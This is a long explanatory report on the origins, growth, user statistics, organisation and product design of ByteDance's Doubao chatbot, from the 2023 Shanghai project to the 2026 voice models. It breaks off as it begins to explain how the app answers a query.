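# How ByteDance's Doubao chatbot began in Shanghai in 2023, how it grew and what it cost

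## ByteDance before Doubao and how AI apps are counted

Doubao is an AI assistant from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. It answers questions in conversation, searches the web and generates images and video. Its name means "bean-paste bun". QuestMobile, a Beijing data firm, estimates that 419 million people used Doubao in September 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *红果免费短剧用户量达4.3亿，超越豆包成抖音集团第二大应用* (2026), a news item on the Chinese portal Ifeng. That is about one in three of China's mobile internet users, whom the firm numbers at 1.281 billion. *ByteDance's plan to dominate AI*, a Financial Times article by Wu and Olcott, traces the app to the summer of 2023, when dozens of ByteDance employees began work in a converted brick warehouse in downtown Shanghai. Their project had no name, and the engineers knew only that they were part of an "AI innovation" unit. ByteDance released Doubao to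 the public that August.

By then ByteDance was one of the world's largest internet companies, but it had started late on the kind of AI that a chatbot needs.

### What ByteDance does and how it earns its money

Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo started ByteDance in 2012 in a rented apartment in Zhongguancun, a technology district of Beijing. Their first success was Toutiao, an app that gathers news from many publishers and selects what to show each reader. ByteDance launched Douyin, a short-video app, in 2016 and TikTok, its counterpart for users outside mainland China, a year later (Gordon, 2025, *China’s ByteDance could be forced to sell TikTok U.S*). Liang replaced Zhang as chief executive in 2021.

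Douyin is still the centre of ByteDance's business in China. QuestMobile put it at 1.029 billion users in September 2026, or four out of every five people on the Chinese mobile internet. Hongguo, an app for free short dramas, was second among the company's apps with 430 million, just ahead of Doubao.

Users watch for free. ByteDance sells advertising in the feeds, earns from goods that merchants sell through videos, and takes a share of what viewers spend on live-stream hosts. KrASIA's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data* cites a person close to the company who describes live streaming as once one of TikTok's biggest sources of revenue. Outsiders do not know how much each line brings in, because ByteDance is private and publishes no accounts. Gordon cites media reports of $155 billion in revenue, almost $40 billion of it from outside China, and of $33 billion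 in profit for 2024; the company declined to comment. Even if those figures are substantially wrong, ByteDance could fund a loss-making chatbot from its own earnings for years. It would have to rely on those earnings more than its rivals Alibaba and Tencent rely on theirs, since they can raise money on the stock market.

Two smaller ByteDance businesses recur in Doubao's history. One is Feishu, sold abroad as Lark, which combines chat, shared documents and video meetings for office use. ByteDance built it for its own staff and later offered it to other companies. It competes with products from Alibaba and Tencent, which have struggled to keep pace, according to an employee at a Chinese messaging company cited in Caixin Global's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China's AI Race* (2026).

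Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, dates from 2021 and at first sold other companies the tools that ByteDance had developed for itself, such as recommendation software and data analysis, according to the newsletter writer aiproem in *ByteDance's AI Legacy and Strategy*. It now also sells access to the Doubao models, the AI models that run the app. ByteDance can therefore use the same research in both a free app for the public and a paid service for businesses.

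### AI at ByteDance before ChatGPT

ByteDance relied on AI long before it had a chatbot. When someone opens Douyin, software predicts which videos from a large stock they are most likely to watch or like, and shows them those. It then uses what they do to make its next predictions. Many people credit this system for the success of Douyin and TikTok.

The company also had a research arm, the AI Lab, set up in 2016 under Wei-Ying Ma, a former manager at Microsoft's research centre in Beijing. The lab's work, which included language, mostly supported existing products. zsjunai's *ByteDance Seed* lists video editing, summaries of Feishu meetings and ad targeting. It is a personal website and a weak source for details, but its list fits what the company was selling at the time.

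A recommendation system picks from existing content, while a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, writes new text. To build a good one, a company has to train a very large model on an enormous amount of writing before it can know what the product will be worth. ByteDance's engineers could see within days whether a change to the feed kept people watching. Language model research had no such quick test, which may be one reason it got little attention.

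OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At ByteDance's annual staff meeting on 30 January 2024, Liang Rubo told employees that the company was "not sensitive enough to external changes". According to TMTPost's *ByteDance Reported to Secretly Create AI Products including Digital Human*, he cited as evidence that the company's half-yearly technical reviews hadn't mentioned GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, until 2023. OpenAI had released the first GPT in 2018.

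Liang was trying to instil a sense of crisis, so he had a motive to make the lapse look bad. Still, the admission was embarrassing, and some of his listeners had presumably attended the meetings he was talking about. aiproem also writes that language models weren't a priority at ByteDance before ChatGPT, but it mentions a management meeting where Liang expressed disappointment, so it may not be independent confirmation.

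ByteDance did not move at full speed after ChatGPT came out, either. According to zsjunai, it first responded in early 2023 by waiting until it was clear which technical route would work. TMTPost, relaying the Chinese news outlet Jiemian, reports that ByteDance considered investing in two AI start-ups, MiniMax and Jieyue Xingchen, but dropped the idea in June 2023 in favour of its own models. The company cannot have been simply idle in those months, however, since South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure* dates the founding of Seed, the research division that now trains the Doubao models, to early 2023. ByteDance seems to have been hesitating over whether to build or buy rather than neglecting AI.

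Other Chinese companies had presented chatbots before ByteDance did. Baidu, China's largest search company, presented Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, and Alibaba and the start-up Zhipu were testing their own chatbots that spring. But Ernie Bot was at first open only to invited testers. Baidu needed regulators' approval to release it to everyone, and did so only on 31 August 2023, the same month Doubao came out.

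OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, the Chinese authorities block access to it, and companies must register public chatbots with the government before running them there. ByteDance's model, then called Yunque, was among the first to get through registration in 2023, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Enters AI Arena with Doubao, Offering Ultra-Low Cost and Versatile Applications* (2024). Some people reached ChatGPT through foreign phone numbers and software that gets around the block. Most of the public had read about it but could not easily use it, so a Chinese company could win them as users without having to beat OpenAI.

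### What counts as an AI app, and what counts as a user

Language models break text into tokens, short pieces that are often only part of a word. They read the user's message as a string of tokens and produce the answer one token at a time. Providers bill by the token. In May 2024 ByteDance's lowest price for businesses was 0.0008 yuan per thousand tokens of prompt, or 0.8 yuan per million.

Training produces an AI model, and inference is running the finished model to answer users. A company pays for a training run once, however many people use the model, but it pays for inference on every answer. A free chatbot therefore becomes more expensive to run as it grows popular, and its costs rise more steeply than those of an app that mainly shows videos made by other people.

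A standalone AI app is one whose main purpose is an AI assistant. Data firms in China call these apps "AI-native". *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, from the American investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), leaves out older products that have merely added AI, such as the design tool Canva. QuestMobile also leaves out the assistants that phone makers install on their own phones, according to a note in 三言财经's *机构：豆包上半年月活超3.8亿，跻身全网APP前16* (2026). By QuestMobile's count, Doubao had 382 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, Alibaba's Qwen had 167 million, and DeepSeek, the chatbot from the Chinese AI lab of the same name, had 130 million.

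The leader of that list would be the same wherever the line between standalone apps was drawn. But the list doesn't show which company's AI reaches the most people in China. Tencent has added AI to its messaging app WeChat, which had 1.154 billion monthly users in the same half-year, and the list doesn't count people who use AI only there.

Monthly active users are the people, or often the devices, that open an app at least once in a month. Daily active users are those that open it on a given day. Tencent Cloud's *MAU* (2025), a help page for developers, describes a system that counts devices for mini-programs, the small apps that run inside a larger host app. The system gives every device an identification number within each host app and counts the numbers active during the month. Someone with a phone and a tablet counts twice, and someone who deletes and reinstalls the host app gets a new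 number.

The period matters just as much. Someone who asks Doubao a single question in a month counts as a monthly user, but as a weekly user in only one week. Figures for different periods also appear side by side with little warning. In December 2025 Gordon reported 157 million monthly users for Doubao, while KrASIA's *Doubao tops China’s AI app rankings* (2025) cited QuestMobile's figure of 155 million weekly users. The monthly figure was almost certainly several months old by then.

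One question a month is enough to count as a monthly user. QuestMobile estimates that in September 2026 the average Doubao user opened the app 72 times and spent 132.5 minutes in it, or about four and a half minutes a day. The average person on the Chinese mobile internet spent 189.8 hours online that month, so Doubao takes up little more than one per cent of a typical user's time on the phone.

### Where the numbers come from

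Only ByteDance can count Doubao's users directly, so everyone else has to estimate. QuestMobile sells databases on app use, and its *Company Profile* names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the users of its data, so it has no obvious reason to favour one of them over the others. The profile does not explain how the firm collects its data.

Firms that count app users usually observe a sample and scale it up. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a firm can see which apps 100,000 phones open, and that 33,000 of them open Doubao in a month. Multiplying that share by 1.281 billion mobile users gives 423 million. If the sample contains too many students, and the true share in the population is 30 per cent, the correct figure is 384 million. Nobody outside the firm would notice this bias of three percentage points, but it adds almost 40 million users to the estimate.

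Figures from two firms show how uncertain these counts are. 李 (2025), in *2025年中国AI类App流量分析报告*, a study by the research company iResearch, counted 74.1 million devices with Doubao in March 2025. According to aiproem, QuestMobile counted 110 million monthly users for the first quarter. The gap was wider for DeepSeek, at 105.5 million against 190 million. Different units cannot explain these gaps, because iResearch counts devices and has the lower numbers, while counts of devices are normally higher than counts of people. For example, 中财网's *AI设备爆发式增长54% 豆包登顶APP增速榜首* (2026), a market report that does not identify its data source, gives 1.479 billion mobile devices active in China in September 2026, some 200 million more than QuestMobile's count of users. The difference must lie mainly in the samples and the statistical models. iResearch warns in its legal notice that its results depend on both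 and that it does not guarantee them.

The two firms did agree that DeepSeek was ahead of Doubao at that point. But iResearch also counted how often people used each app, and by that measure Doubao led in March 2025, with 3.29 billion uses to DeepSeek's 2.28 billion.

Aicpb, which publishes a monthly "AI Product Ranking", is the other source often cited in the Chinese press. Its March 2026 list ranked ChatGPT, Doubao and Qwen as the three largest AI apps in the world, according to GMT8 Press (2026). The English text gives Qwen "2.03 billion" users, more than China's population. Chinese counts large numbers in units of a hundred million, and the translator evidently made an error by a factor of ten. The intended figure of 203 million is still well above QuestMobile's 167 million for the half-year, but Qwen had just grown by 552 per cent, and a count taken at the peak of such a surge need not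 match one for a longer period.

Even QuestMobile's figures do not always measure the same thing. Its 382 million for the first half of 2026 comes from a ranking of apps. Its 419 million for September comes from a table of "deduplicated" totals, which appear to combine the app with mini-programs and count anyone who uses both only once. The difference of 37 million may include both new users and people who never installed the app.

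Companies' own figures can be closer to the truth or much further from it, depending on what they count. When ByteDance presented its models in May 2024, it said Doubao had more than 26 million monthly users and over 100 million downloads. According to Peng in *China's AI App Monthly Active Users Hit 100 Million in November*, QuestMobile estimated 27.5 million monthly users for the end of June. The two figures are close, which is some reason to trust the firm's numbers for this app, at least in its early days. Downloads were nearly four times the number of monthly users because the download total can only rise, while people who try an app once and leave drop out of the monthly count.

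Baidu announced in April 2024 that Ernie Bot had 200 million users. A month later, the Bloomberg reporter Zhang (2024) wrote in *TikTok-owner ByteDance takes the lead in the race* that Doubao had overtaken it in popularity, although Doubao's reported user count was a fraction of Ernie Bot's. Both claims can be right if Baidu counted everyone who had ever signed up, which seems likely.

ByteDance also publishes its models' daily token use. One of its executives said in October 2025 that this had risen from 12.7 trillion tokens in March to more than 30 trillion in September. These totals can't be converted into a number of app users, because business customers of Volcano Engine use the same models. Token use per task also varies widely. One long task by an agent, an AI system that works through several steps with software on its own, can consume as many tokens as hundreds of ordinary chats.

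## The unnamed Shanghai project and the launch of August 2023

Doubao's origins are harder to check than its user numbers because ByteDance confirmed little at the time and most of what reporters have learned comes from unnamed employees.

### The accounts of the founding

Wu and Olcott describe the work in the Shanghai warehouse as a "secret mission". The team's first task was to build ByteDance's next super-app, an app that people use for many everyday purposes. The planned app was a mass-market chatbot like ChatGPT. The Brazilian magazine Exame published the same story in July 2026, including the missing name and the "AI innovation" unit. It was probably retelling the Financial Times, so the two articles are best treated as one account.

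On 18 May 2026, Tencent News carried a Chinese investigation by Zheng Keshu and Gao Honghao, whose title translates roughly as "Making Doubao". *Building Doubao* (2026), an entry on EarlyTerms, a website that tracks new expressions, describes it as an 8,000-word piece, based on insider accounts, that follows Doubao from a "secretive 2023 Shanghai startup" through its product decisions and failed bets.

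Exame published two months after the Chinese investigation, so it could have drawn on that too. But the two are known to share only the year, the city and the secrecy, which are too general to show borrowing. Exame's more distinctive details also appear in the Financial Times. Reporters on both investigations relied on insiders and may have spoken to some of the same people, so the agreement between the investigations is weaker confirmation than it looks. "Startup" is also a loose description of a team that worked inside one of the world's largest internet companies from the start.

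### What ByteDance had before the summer

The people in the warehouse had earlier work to build on. ByteDance set up its first team for large AI models in January 2023, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Gathers Multiple Executives to Increase AI R&D*, an English article from early 2024 based on reporting by the Chinese outlet Tech Planet. The search department led the work on language models with around a dozen people, and a group that made creative tools led the work on image models. The AI Lab lent some of its staff. ByteDance called Zhu Wenjia back from Singapore, where he had been responsible for TikTok's technology, to lead the business side.

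A dozen people is a small team for a company of ByteDance's size. The small team is consistent with management not yet having decided whether to build its own models or invest in somebody else's.

Zhang Yiming was meanwhile studying AI. He had stepped down as chief executive two years earlier but still helped plan ByteDance's main strategic moves, according to an April 2023 Chinese report reproduced by Wenxuecity (2023). An unnamed ByteDance employee told the report's journalists that Zhang had begun reading AI papers and often shared what he had learned and his thoughts on ChatGPT with colleagues. According to Pandaily, the magazine Chinese Entrepreneur reported in May that he often read OpenAI's papers late into the night.

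The heads of rival companies were more directly involved. Before Baidu began testing Ernie Bot, its founder Robin Li met the project team every evening, and the team slept at the office for a time. Alibaba's chief executive, Daniel Zhang, personally monitored his company's new AI project.

The reading of Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, shows that he cared about language models by the spring of 2023, but not that he started the chatbot project. Zhu Wenjia seems more likely to have started it, since he led the team whose models the chatbot needed and, by November, the business side of the department that ran it. This is a guess based on his positions.

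By the middle of the year ByteDance was moving managers from other businesses into the model team, including Lu You, who had been Douyin's head of social responsibility. This effort produced Yunque, ByteDance's first in-house large language model. The company then tested it in several products, including a Feishu assistant called My AI and a chatbot code-named Grace.

### Grace, the version before Doubao

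Li (2023) reported in *ByteDance Said to Launch ChatGPT-Like Grace Public Beta, Jumping into AIGC Market* that Tech Planet learned of Grace in early June 2023, when ByteDance employees were already testing it. A ByteDance spokesperson confirmed the project to Bloomberg that month without giving details. June 2023 is the firmest date in the early history because it rests on a statement from the company.

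An anonymous tester told Bloomberg that a pop-up message greeting employees described Grace as using several large language models. Pandaily mentions only Yunque. "Several" may refer to different versions of Yunque, but ByteDance could also have been trying out other companies' models while its own was unfinished. It did deal with other model makers through Volcano Engine, which opened a service in late June that gave businesses access to large models from seven outside companies and research institutes. One was MiniMax, a start-up that ByteDance had been considering investing in until that month.

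By 7 August Grace had a test website. Visitors needed an invitation or an authorised account, and they logged in with an email address or a Lark account. They typed questions into a chat box and could like or dislike each answer, or ask for a new one. Grace also drew pictures from written descriptions, and users could ask it to improve existing ones. A request for Doraemon, the Japanese cartoon cat, produced several versions.

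Tech Planet judged from users' screenshots that Grace could basically meet people's needs but had room for improvement in both conversation and drawing. The project's manager told the outlet that Grace was "not a mature product yet" and was far behind the leading foreign products. The manager had an obvious interest in lowering expectations, because the unfinished product had just appeared in the news. Still, ByteDance released the app to the public within weeks.

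Accounts differ on how much Grace mattered inside the company. One employee who had worked on it told Tech Planet that ByteDance valued the project highly because it might become Douyin's first AI product, and that everyone worked overtime to perfect it. aiproem calls Doubao a side project that later became the company's flag-bearer. The employee may have overstated the project's importance, since people tend to remember their own projects as important and the interview took place after the launch. But the two accounts could both be right, because a few dozen people could have been working very hard, with senior managers watching, on something that was still tiny next to Douyin.

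### Testing the dates

If the project began in the summer of 2023, ByteDance had at most three months before the release, and perhaps only a few weeks. That is plausible if the app was built around an existing prototype, though it would be very fast for a new chatbot and its model. By early August, Grace could already hold a conversation and collect ratings, and staff had been testing it for at least two months. The remaining work presumably included phone apps, a public name and official approval.

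The accounts probably mean different things by "began". Pandaily starts with the model team in January, while the Financial Times seems to start when a dedicated group moved into the warehouse to make a product for the public. The second date is a reasonable one for the start of the app, but not for the start of ByteDance's work on language models.

The missing name is harder to explain, because testers already knew a ByteDance chatbot as Grace by early June. The Financial Times may mean only that the project had no public name yet. The Shanghai engineers may also have started separately from the people testing Grace, or may not have been told which product they were working on. Either of these last two possibilities would fit with the engineers knowing only that they belonged to an "AI innovation" unit.

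The project was only partly secret. Chinese technology news reported in June that ByteDance was testing a chatbot. The company probably still kept quiet about the Shanghai team, its plans and how seriously it took them. Secrecy was also common in ByteDance's AI work. South China Morning Post's *AI takes priority at TikTok owner ByteDance* reported in early 2024 that the company was developing AI products in secret. ByteDance had a commercial reason to reveal as little as possible before a release, since Baidu, Alibaba and several start-ups were working on very similar products.

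Pandaily also reports that ByteDance created a new Shanghai team for AI applications at the end of 2023, when Doubao had already been public for months. The sentence follows a passage about AI projects under Han Shangyou, the head of Douyin, and Liu Xiaobing, who ran technology for ByteDance's commercial products, so it may concern a different team. If it is the same team, either Pandaily or the Financial Times has the wrong date.

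A job advertisement from Flow, a new ByteDance department, gives some support to the Financial Times's account. ChainCatcher's *ByteDance has established a new AI department called Flow* (2023) summarised the advertisement on 27 November. In the advertisement, Flow described itself as an "AI innovation business team" that had already launched Doubao. The label that the Shanghai engineers remembered was therefore in use in 2023, and their unit was probably part of what became Flow. The summary does not give the team's location.

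It is unclear why ByteDance, which has its headquarters in Beijing, chose Shanghai. The city's supply of skilled people may have been one reason. MiniMax and Fudan University, two of the seven suppliers of models to Volcano Engine that June, are based there. Alex Zhu, who later took charge of Doubao's product side, had also built Musical.ly in Shanghai, a video app that ByteDance bought in 2017 and merged into TikTok. If he was already involved in the summer of 2023, that would help explain the location, but his role is clear only from the following winter.

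### Registration and release

To turn the test website into a public app, ByteDance had to comply with China's interim rules on generative AI, which cover systems that produce text, images or other content and took effect on 15 August 2023. The rules require a security assessment and a filing of the algorithm for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which clearly include a general chatbot. They do not cover systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so ByteDance could test Grace on its own employees. It was less clear whether this exemption covered an invitation-only website for outsiders, but Baidu had tested Ernie Bot with invited users since March.

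The registration rule also applies to downloads, so app stores could not carry a chatbot while its maker waited for registration, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *ByteDance's Doubao is China's top ChatGPT-like app*. Yunque cleared registration early, so ByteDance lost little time to its Chinese competitors at this stage, though it had started later than some of them.

ByteDance released the chatbot later in August under the public name Doubao, which replaced Grace. The app competed directly with Baidu's Ernie Bot and Alibaba's Qwen.

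Unnamed sources told Tech Planet that Doubao had 2 million monthly users in December 2023 and twice as many in January 2024. Tech Planet asked ByteDance to confirm the figures and got no response. If the figures are right, four months after its launch Doubao had reached only a tiny part of the audience that ByteDance's other apps already had.

### Cici, the version for other countries

ByteDance also launched an overseas version in August 2023, according to the Wikipedia article *Doubao*. It was first called Cici and is now called Dola. The launch month is less certain than Doubao's, but Flow's job advertisement confirms that Cici was out by late November.

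ByteDance built Cici and its other overseas AI products on models from foreign companies, according to Pandaily, while Doubao ran on Yunque. ByteDance could therefore offer a chatbot abroad without waiting for its own model to catch up with the foreign ones, but Cici depended on suppliers whose models were also available to competitors.

Soon after its launch, Cici was the top app on Google Play in Argentina and Peru, and it hovered around tenth place in the Philippines and Indonesia. Store rankings mainly reflect recent downloads, not lasting use. But Doubao still had only a few million users in China at the time, and there was no reason yet to think it would become more important than Cici.

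ByteDance had tried a chatbot for foreign users before Cici. Li mentions reports from May 2023 that TikTok was testing Tako, which answered questions and chatted with people inside the video app.

### The team's place in ByteDance

In the second half of 2023, ByteDance began to form Flow, a unit for Doubao, Cici and several other products, out of the existing model team and parts of other businesses. The Chinese outlet 36Kr broke the news in November, citing several independent sources, and ChainCatcher relayed it. Hong Dingkun, ByteDance's vice president of technology, led the technical side. Zhu Wenjia led the business side and also headed the model team, so he was responsible for both Doubao and the models it ran on.

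Alex Zhu does not appear in that November list. Pandaily's account from early 2024 lists him, under his Chinese name Zhu Jun, as vice president of product and strategy, responsible for Flow's products. He ran the AI work with Zhu Wenjia and Hong Dingkun. South China Morning Post reported that both Zhus' responsibilities had changed by early 2024, which may be why the lists differ. This evidence doesn't establish that Alex Zhu founded Doubao, but he was in charge of the product within about half a year of its release. He also knew how to build a consumer app for a young audience, which few people in language model research did.

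It is less clear whom the Shanghai unit reported to before Flow existed. Zhu Wenjia is again the most likely answer, given his position before and after that summer.

Pandaily puts the product teams for Doubao and Cici at around 50 people in early 2024. It also mentions about ten who worked on Cici, but the English text doesn't make clear whether the 50 includes them. The Financial Times wrote of "dozens" of employees in the warehouse, which fits either total, so the team may have grown very little in its first half-year. These figures exclude the researchers who trained the models.

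Flow was short of staff, so from November it advertised many openings to employees in other departments. Qi Junyuan, a vice president who had worked on Feishu's products, transferred to Flow. Vahid Haghzare, who runs a recruitment firm for technology jobs in Asia, told the South China Morning Post that for six to nine months companies across the market had been requesting people with generative AI skills. An AI researcher at a large American company told The Verge that recruitment emails from ByteDance arrived "very regularly".

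That remark comes from a December 2023 article, copied on techyes.pages.dev (2023), about ByteDance's use of OpenAI's technology to build a competitor. The reporter inferred that the team behind "Project Seed", ByteDance's effort to build its own model, must have been under tremendous pressure to deliver quickly, because people in the industry considered ByteDance's behaviour very unusual for such a large company. This fits the overtime on Grace and the rush to release a product that its own manager considered immature.

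By August 2026, Flow had become a top-level unit of ByteDance alongside Seed and Douyin, according to TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026). Two weeks earlier, ByteDance had begun to merge the product teams of Doubao and Feishu, as TechNode reported in *ByteDance restructures AI business, merging Doubao and Feishu product teams* (2026).

### The other AI apps of 2023 and 2024

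Stories about the warehouse can give the impression that ByteDance staked everything on a single chatbot. In fact it had launched more than ten AI products in China and abroad by early 2024. Pandaily compares Flow's approach to making dumplings, and teams outside Flow were producing their own. The main ones were these:

| Product | Purpose | Stage in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Coze | Lets people build their own AI applications | Available in China and abroad |
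| Hualu | Conversations and stories with AI characters that users design | Internal testing |
| PicPic | Probably image creation | Internal research and development |
| ChitChop | A collection of AI tools | Available abroad |
| BagelBell | Interactive stories | Available abroad |
| Dreamina | Makes images with AI | Launched by the team behind Jianying, ByteDance's video editor |
| Hippo Love Learning | Study help for teenagers | Launched quietly by ByteDance's education business |
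| Gauthmath | Homework help from photos of exercises | Available abroad, converted into an AI assistant |

Several of these products overlapped with Doubao. Hualu was also a kind of chatbot, in which users could give a character a personality, name and voice and then talk to it. Douyin had added an AI search function and a companion chatbot called Douyin Xiaoqing, and the advertising business had a tool that produced material for online shops. Having so many teams let ByteDance see which products caught on before it decided where to concentrate, but the teams duplicated work at a time when Flow could not find enough people.

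In early 2024 it was far from obvious that Doubao would take the lead. Zhang Nan, one of ByteDance's most senior managers, had just stepped down as chief executive of Douyin Group to concentrate on CapCut, the overseas counterpart of Jianying. Insiders told Tech Planet that she had spent most of the past year on CapCut's business and was preparing a product for AI-generated images and video. The chatbot team was still recruiting from other departments.

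Some of the other products survived under new names. Hualu was released to the public as Maoxiang, and Dreamina became Jimeng in China, where it grew into ByteDance's main app for AI images and video. None of them attracted an audience close to Doubao's. Trying many apps at once helps explain why ByteDance had a successful one, but its wealth alone does not, since it backed all of these products and most of them stayed small.

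## How the app was designed and its model's weaknesses worked around

Model quality probably did not set Doubao apart from ByteDance's other AI products. EarlyTerms, summarising the investigation "Making Doubao", calls the model's performance mediocre. The product team had more control over how the app looked and sounded, what users could do with it, and which of the model's mistakes they saw than over the model itself.

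### A name, a face and a way of talking

Alex Zhu, the vice president in charge of the product, said in 2024 that he wanted the chatbot to come across as a person because people talk to it in ordinary language instead of tapping through menus. He chose the name "Doubao" because it sounded like a close friend's nickname. He also wanted the assistant to stay close to its users wherever they were and to adapt to each of them.

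The name suited people who had no interest in language models. "Doubao" means bean-paste bun, a cheap snack familiar to children in China. Baidu had given its chatbot a literary-sounding Chinese name, Wenxin Yiyan, and the name of Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, now Qwen, suggested answers to "a thousand questions". By autumn 2024 Baidu had renamed its app Wenxiaoyan, using "xiao", which means "little" and is common in nicknames. Baidu seems to have wanted a friendlier name too, though it may have had other reasons for the change. In *China’s hottest AI bot*, a South China Morning Post article from that autumn, Jiang attributes Doubao's popularity to ByteDance's money, its product team and a "human touch" in the design.

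Doubao's avatar is a cartoon young woman known as "Sister Dou". ByteDance evidently values the character even for business customers. Its office product, Doubao Work, returned to the Sister Dou logo on 12 November 2026, according to DoNews' *豆包工作开放第三方模型，三个任务实测性价比惊人*.

The chatty tone follows from the same idea. Developers can set a chatbot's tone by rewarding answers in the style they want during training, and by adding the same hidden instructions to every conversation. Doubao's manner appeals especially to children. 钛媒体's *字节三个男人，盘出两张豆包脸*, a commentary from November 2026, describes the app as a close friend to many primary school pupils, quick with words but sometimes dim, and unable to draw 13 eggs correctly. A friendly voice may also make people trust an answer too much, and young children are less able to check it.

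Doubao was useful even to people who did not want an artificial friend, which helps explain why it grew so large. Warmth alone can't explain its growth, because Hualu, ByteDance's app for talking to invented characters, put even more emphasis on companionship and stayed small.

### One free app for many purposes

By autumn 2024 Doubao could write emails, summarise long texts, analyse data, search the web and generate images, audio and video. ChatGPT had only recently gained web search. Zhu Jiahui, who sells software in Beijing, told Jiang that he used Doubao often because it was easy to use despite its many features. Cheng, a consultant in Hangzhou, praised it for editing text and putting it in logical order. Two satisfied users are not much evidence, but both were adults with jobs, although the app's name and cartoon suggest a younger audience.

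ByteDance included picture and homework functions in Doubao even though it had Jimeng for pictures and separate education apps. Someone who came for help with an email could then discover the other functions without another download. Students could photograph an exercise and get an answer, which was useful enough for cheating that ByteDance and Tencent planned to switch the function off in their assistants during the 2026 college entrance exam, according to DoNews' *豆包*, a running list of short news items.

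Beginners need to learn little to make pictures with Doubao. *一本学通AI绘画与视频生成*, a handbook from Tsinghua University Press, gives an example using Doubao's website. Readers click on image generation, describe a young woman jogging through a park on a sunny morning, and choose "portrait photography" as the style and 4:3 as the format. Doubao then offers four pictures. In January 2026 the Museum of Art Pudong in Shanghai made Doubao its official AI guide, so that visitors could ask about the work in front of them. The next month ByteDance added Seedance 2.0, a model that generates video with matching sound.

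Most of these features have stayed free. When ByteDance was preparing a paid edition in June 2026, it promised to keep search, writing, images, and voice and video conversations free, according to 凤凰网's *拿“Codex”当馅儿，豆包才值钱* (2026). Free access mattered most for people who were curious but had no task in mind, since they were unlikely to pay to find out what a chatbot was good for.

One app can hold only so much. By November 2026 Doubao's side menu listed the main chat, new chats, plug-ins and skills, and projects, and ByteDance was testing a shopping entry beside them, according to 钛媒体's *豆包侧边栏放进购物入口*. ByteDance had moved long office tasks to a separate brand, Doubao Work, in August, according to DoNews' *豆包工作”撕开入口，大厂AI办公的终局猜想* (2026). Such work is hard to track in a chat window. In 凤凰网's *能刷抖音、替人给商家打电话，字节小豆深度实测* (2026), a reviewer of Xiaodou, a personal assistant that ByteDance opened to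 invited testers on 24 November, complained that finished tasks got lost among the messages.

Zhu's wish to keep Doubao close to its users also led ByteDance into hardware, with less success. In October 2024 the company released Ola Friend, earphones that run on a Doubao model. It suspended a project for Doubao glasses in February 2026, reportedly because it could not make them different enough from other products.

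### Voice calls and Seeduplex

Users can also talk to Doubao as if on a phone call. To type Chinese on a phone, most people spell a word's sound in Latin letters and then pick the right characters from a list. Speaking is easier for small children and many older people. QuestMobile named older people and residents of smaller cities as sources of new users for AI apps in early 2026. Voice may have helped attract them, but this finding does not prove it.

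Older voice assistants handled a conversation as a series of separate steps. One program treated a pause as the end of the user's turn, so someone who stopped for a second to think could get an answer to half a question. Another program turned the recording into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a fourth program read it aloud. Every step added delay, and the conversion to text discarded the speaker's intonation.

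In January 2025, ByteDance replaced the chain in Doubao with a single model that took in speech and produced speech. ByteDance Seed's *Doubao Realtime Voice Model* (2025) reports a delay of about 700 milliseconds for the model alone and lists smooth handling of interruptions among the model's abilities. But the model was half-duplex, meaning that it and the user took turns, as on a walkie-talkie.

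In a full-duplex system, sound travels in both directions at once, as on a telephone. This is closer to how people talk, but harder to build. *OmniFlatten*, a research paper on the same problem, lists the main difficulties as interruptions, overlapping speech and backchannels (the small "mm-hm" sounds of a listener).

Seeduplex, which ByteDance introduced on 9 April 2026 and rolled out to the whole Doubao app, is a full-duplex model, meaning that it keeps processing sound from the microphone while it speaks. It uses that sound and the conversation so far to determine whether to start a reply, keep listening or react to an interruption. In examples from ByteDance Seed's *Introducing Seed Full-Duplex Speech LLM* (2026), the model waits while a user practising for a job interview in English searches for words, and stops speaking if the user says "Wait a moment, let me take notes". It should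 also ignore a car navigation system's spoken directions and a user's few words to a delivery driver at the door.

In another of ByteDance's examples, Seeduplex picks up a recording about Hangzhou playing in the background and uses it in a conversation about the user's planned trip there. A call can therefore also take in the words of other people in the room, who may not know that an AI system is processing them.

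To run the model for a large audience, ByteDance used two common ways of saving computation. In speculative decoding, a quick method drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. Quantisation stores the numbers inside a model with less precision. ByteDance reports the following changes from the previous voice model:

| Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|
| False responses and false interruptions amid complex noise | Halved |
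| Cases in which the AI cuts in on the user in complex scenarios | 40% fewer |
| Delay after the user finishes speaking | About 250 milliseconds shorter |
| Delay in reacting when the user interrupts | About 300 milliseconds shorter |
| Average rating for judging when the user has finished | Up 8% |
| Average rating for fluency of dialogue | Up 12% |
| Satisfaction with calls in the app | Up "an absolute 8.34%" |

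The satisfaction figure comes from a large A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. This is better evidence than a laboratory rating because the callers were ordinary users with their own reasons for calling. "Absolute" presumably means percentage points, so if, say, 60 per cent of callers had been satisfied before, 68.34 per cent would be satisfied after. A relative gain of 8.34 per cent would bring the share only to about 65 per cent. ByteDance does not give the starting level or the question it asked callers, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement felt to them. It also reports longer calls and better retention, but gives no figures for either.

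All of these numbers come from the company that built the model, and its comparison with other companies' apps identifies them only by letter. ByteDance Seed does concede that Seeduplex is still considerably less fluent overall than people are in conversation, although it reacted to interruptions slightly better than the average person. Backchannels were still left for future work. The gain is probably real, since complaints about slow and premature replies also fell, but its exact size is less certain than a figure with two decimal places implies.

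ByteDance followed it on 5 August 2026 with SeedRealtime, which adds the camera so that users can show Doubao something while talking about it. Yicai Global (2026) reported that the model was available in the app from the start. According to ByteDance's own figures, it halves conversational timing problems compared with a chain of separate programs (cited in van Weelie, 2026, *ByteDance launches SeedRealtime*).

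### From a question to an answer

A user might ask Doubao how much she would get back for a 1,200-yuan plane ticket and which number to call. ByteDance has described only parts of how the app handles such a question, so the rest is inferred from how chatbots with web search usually work.

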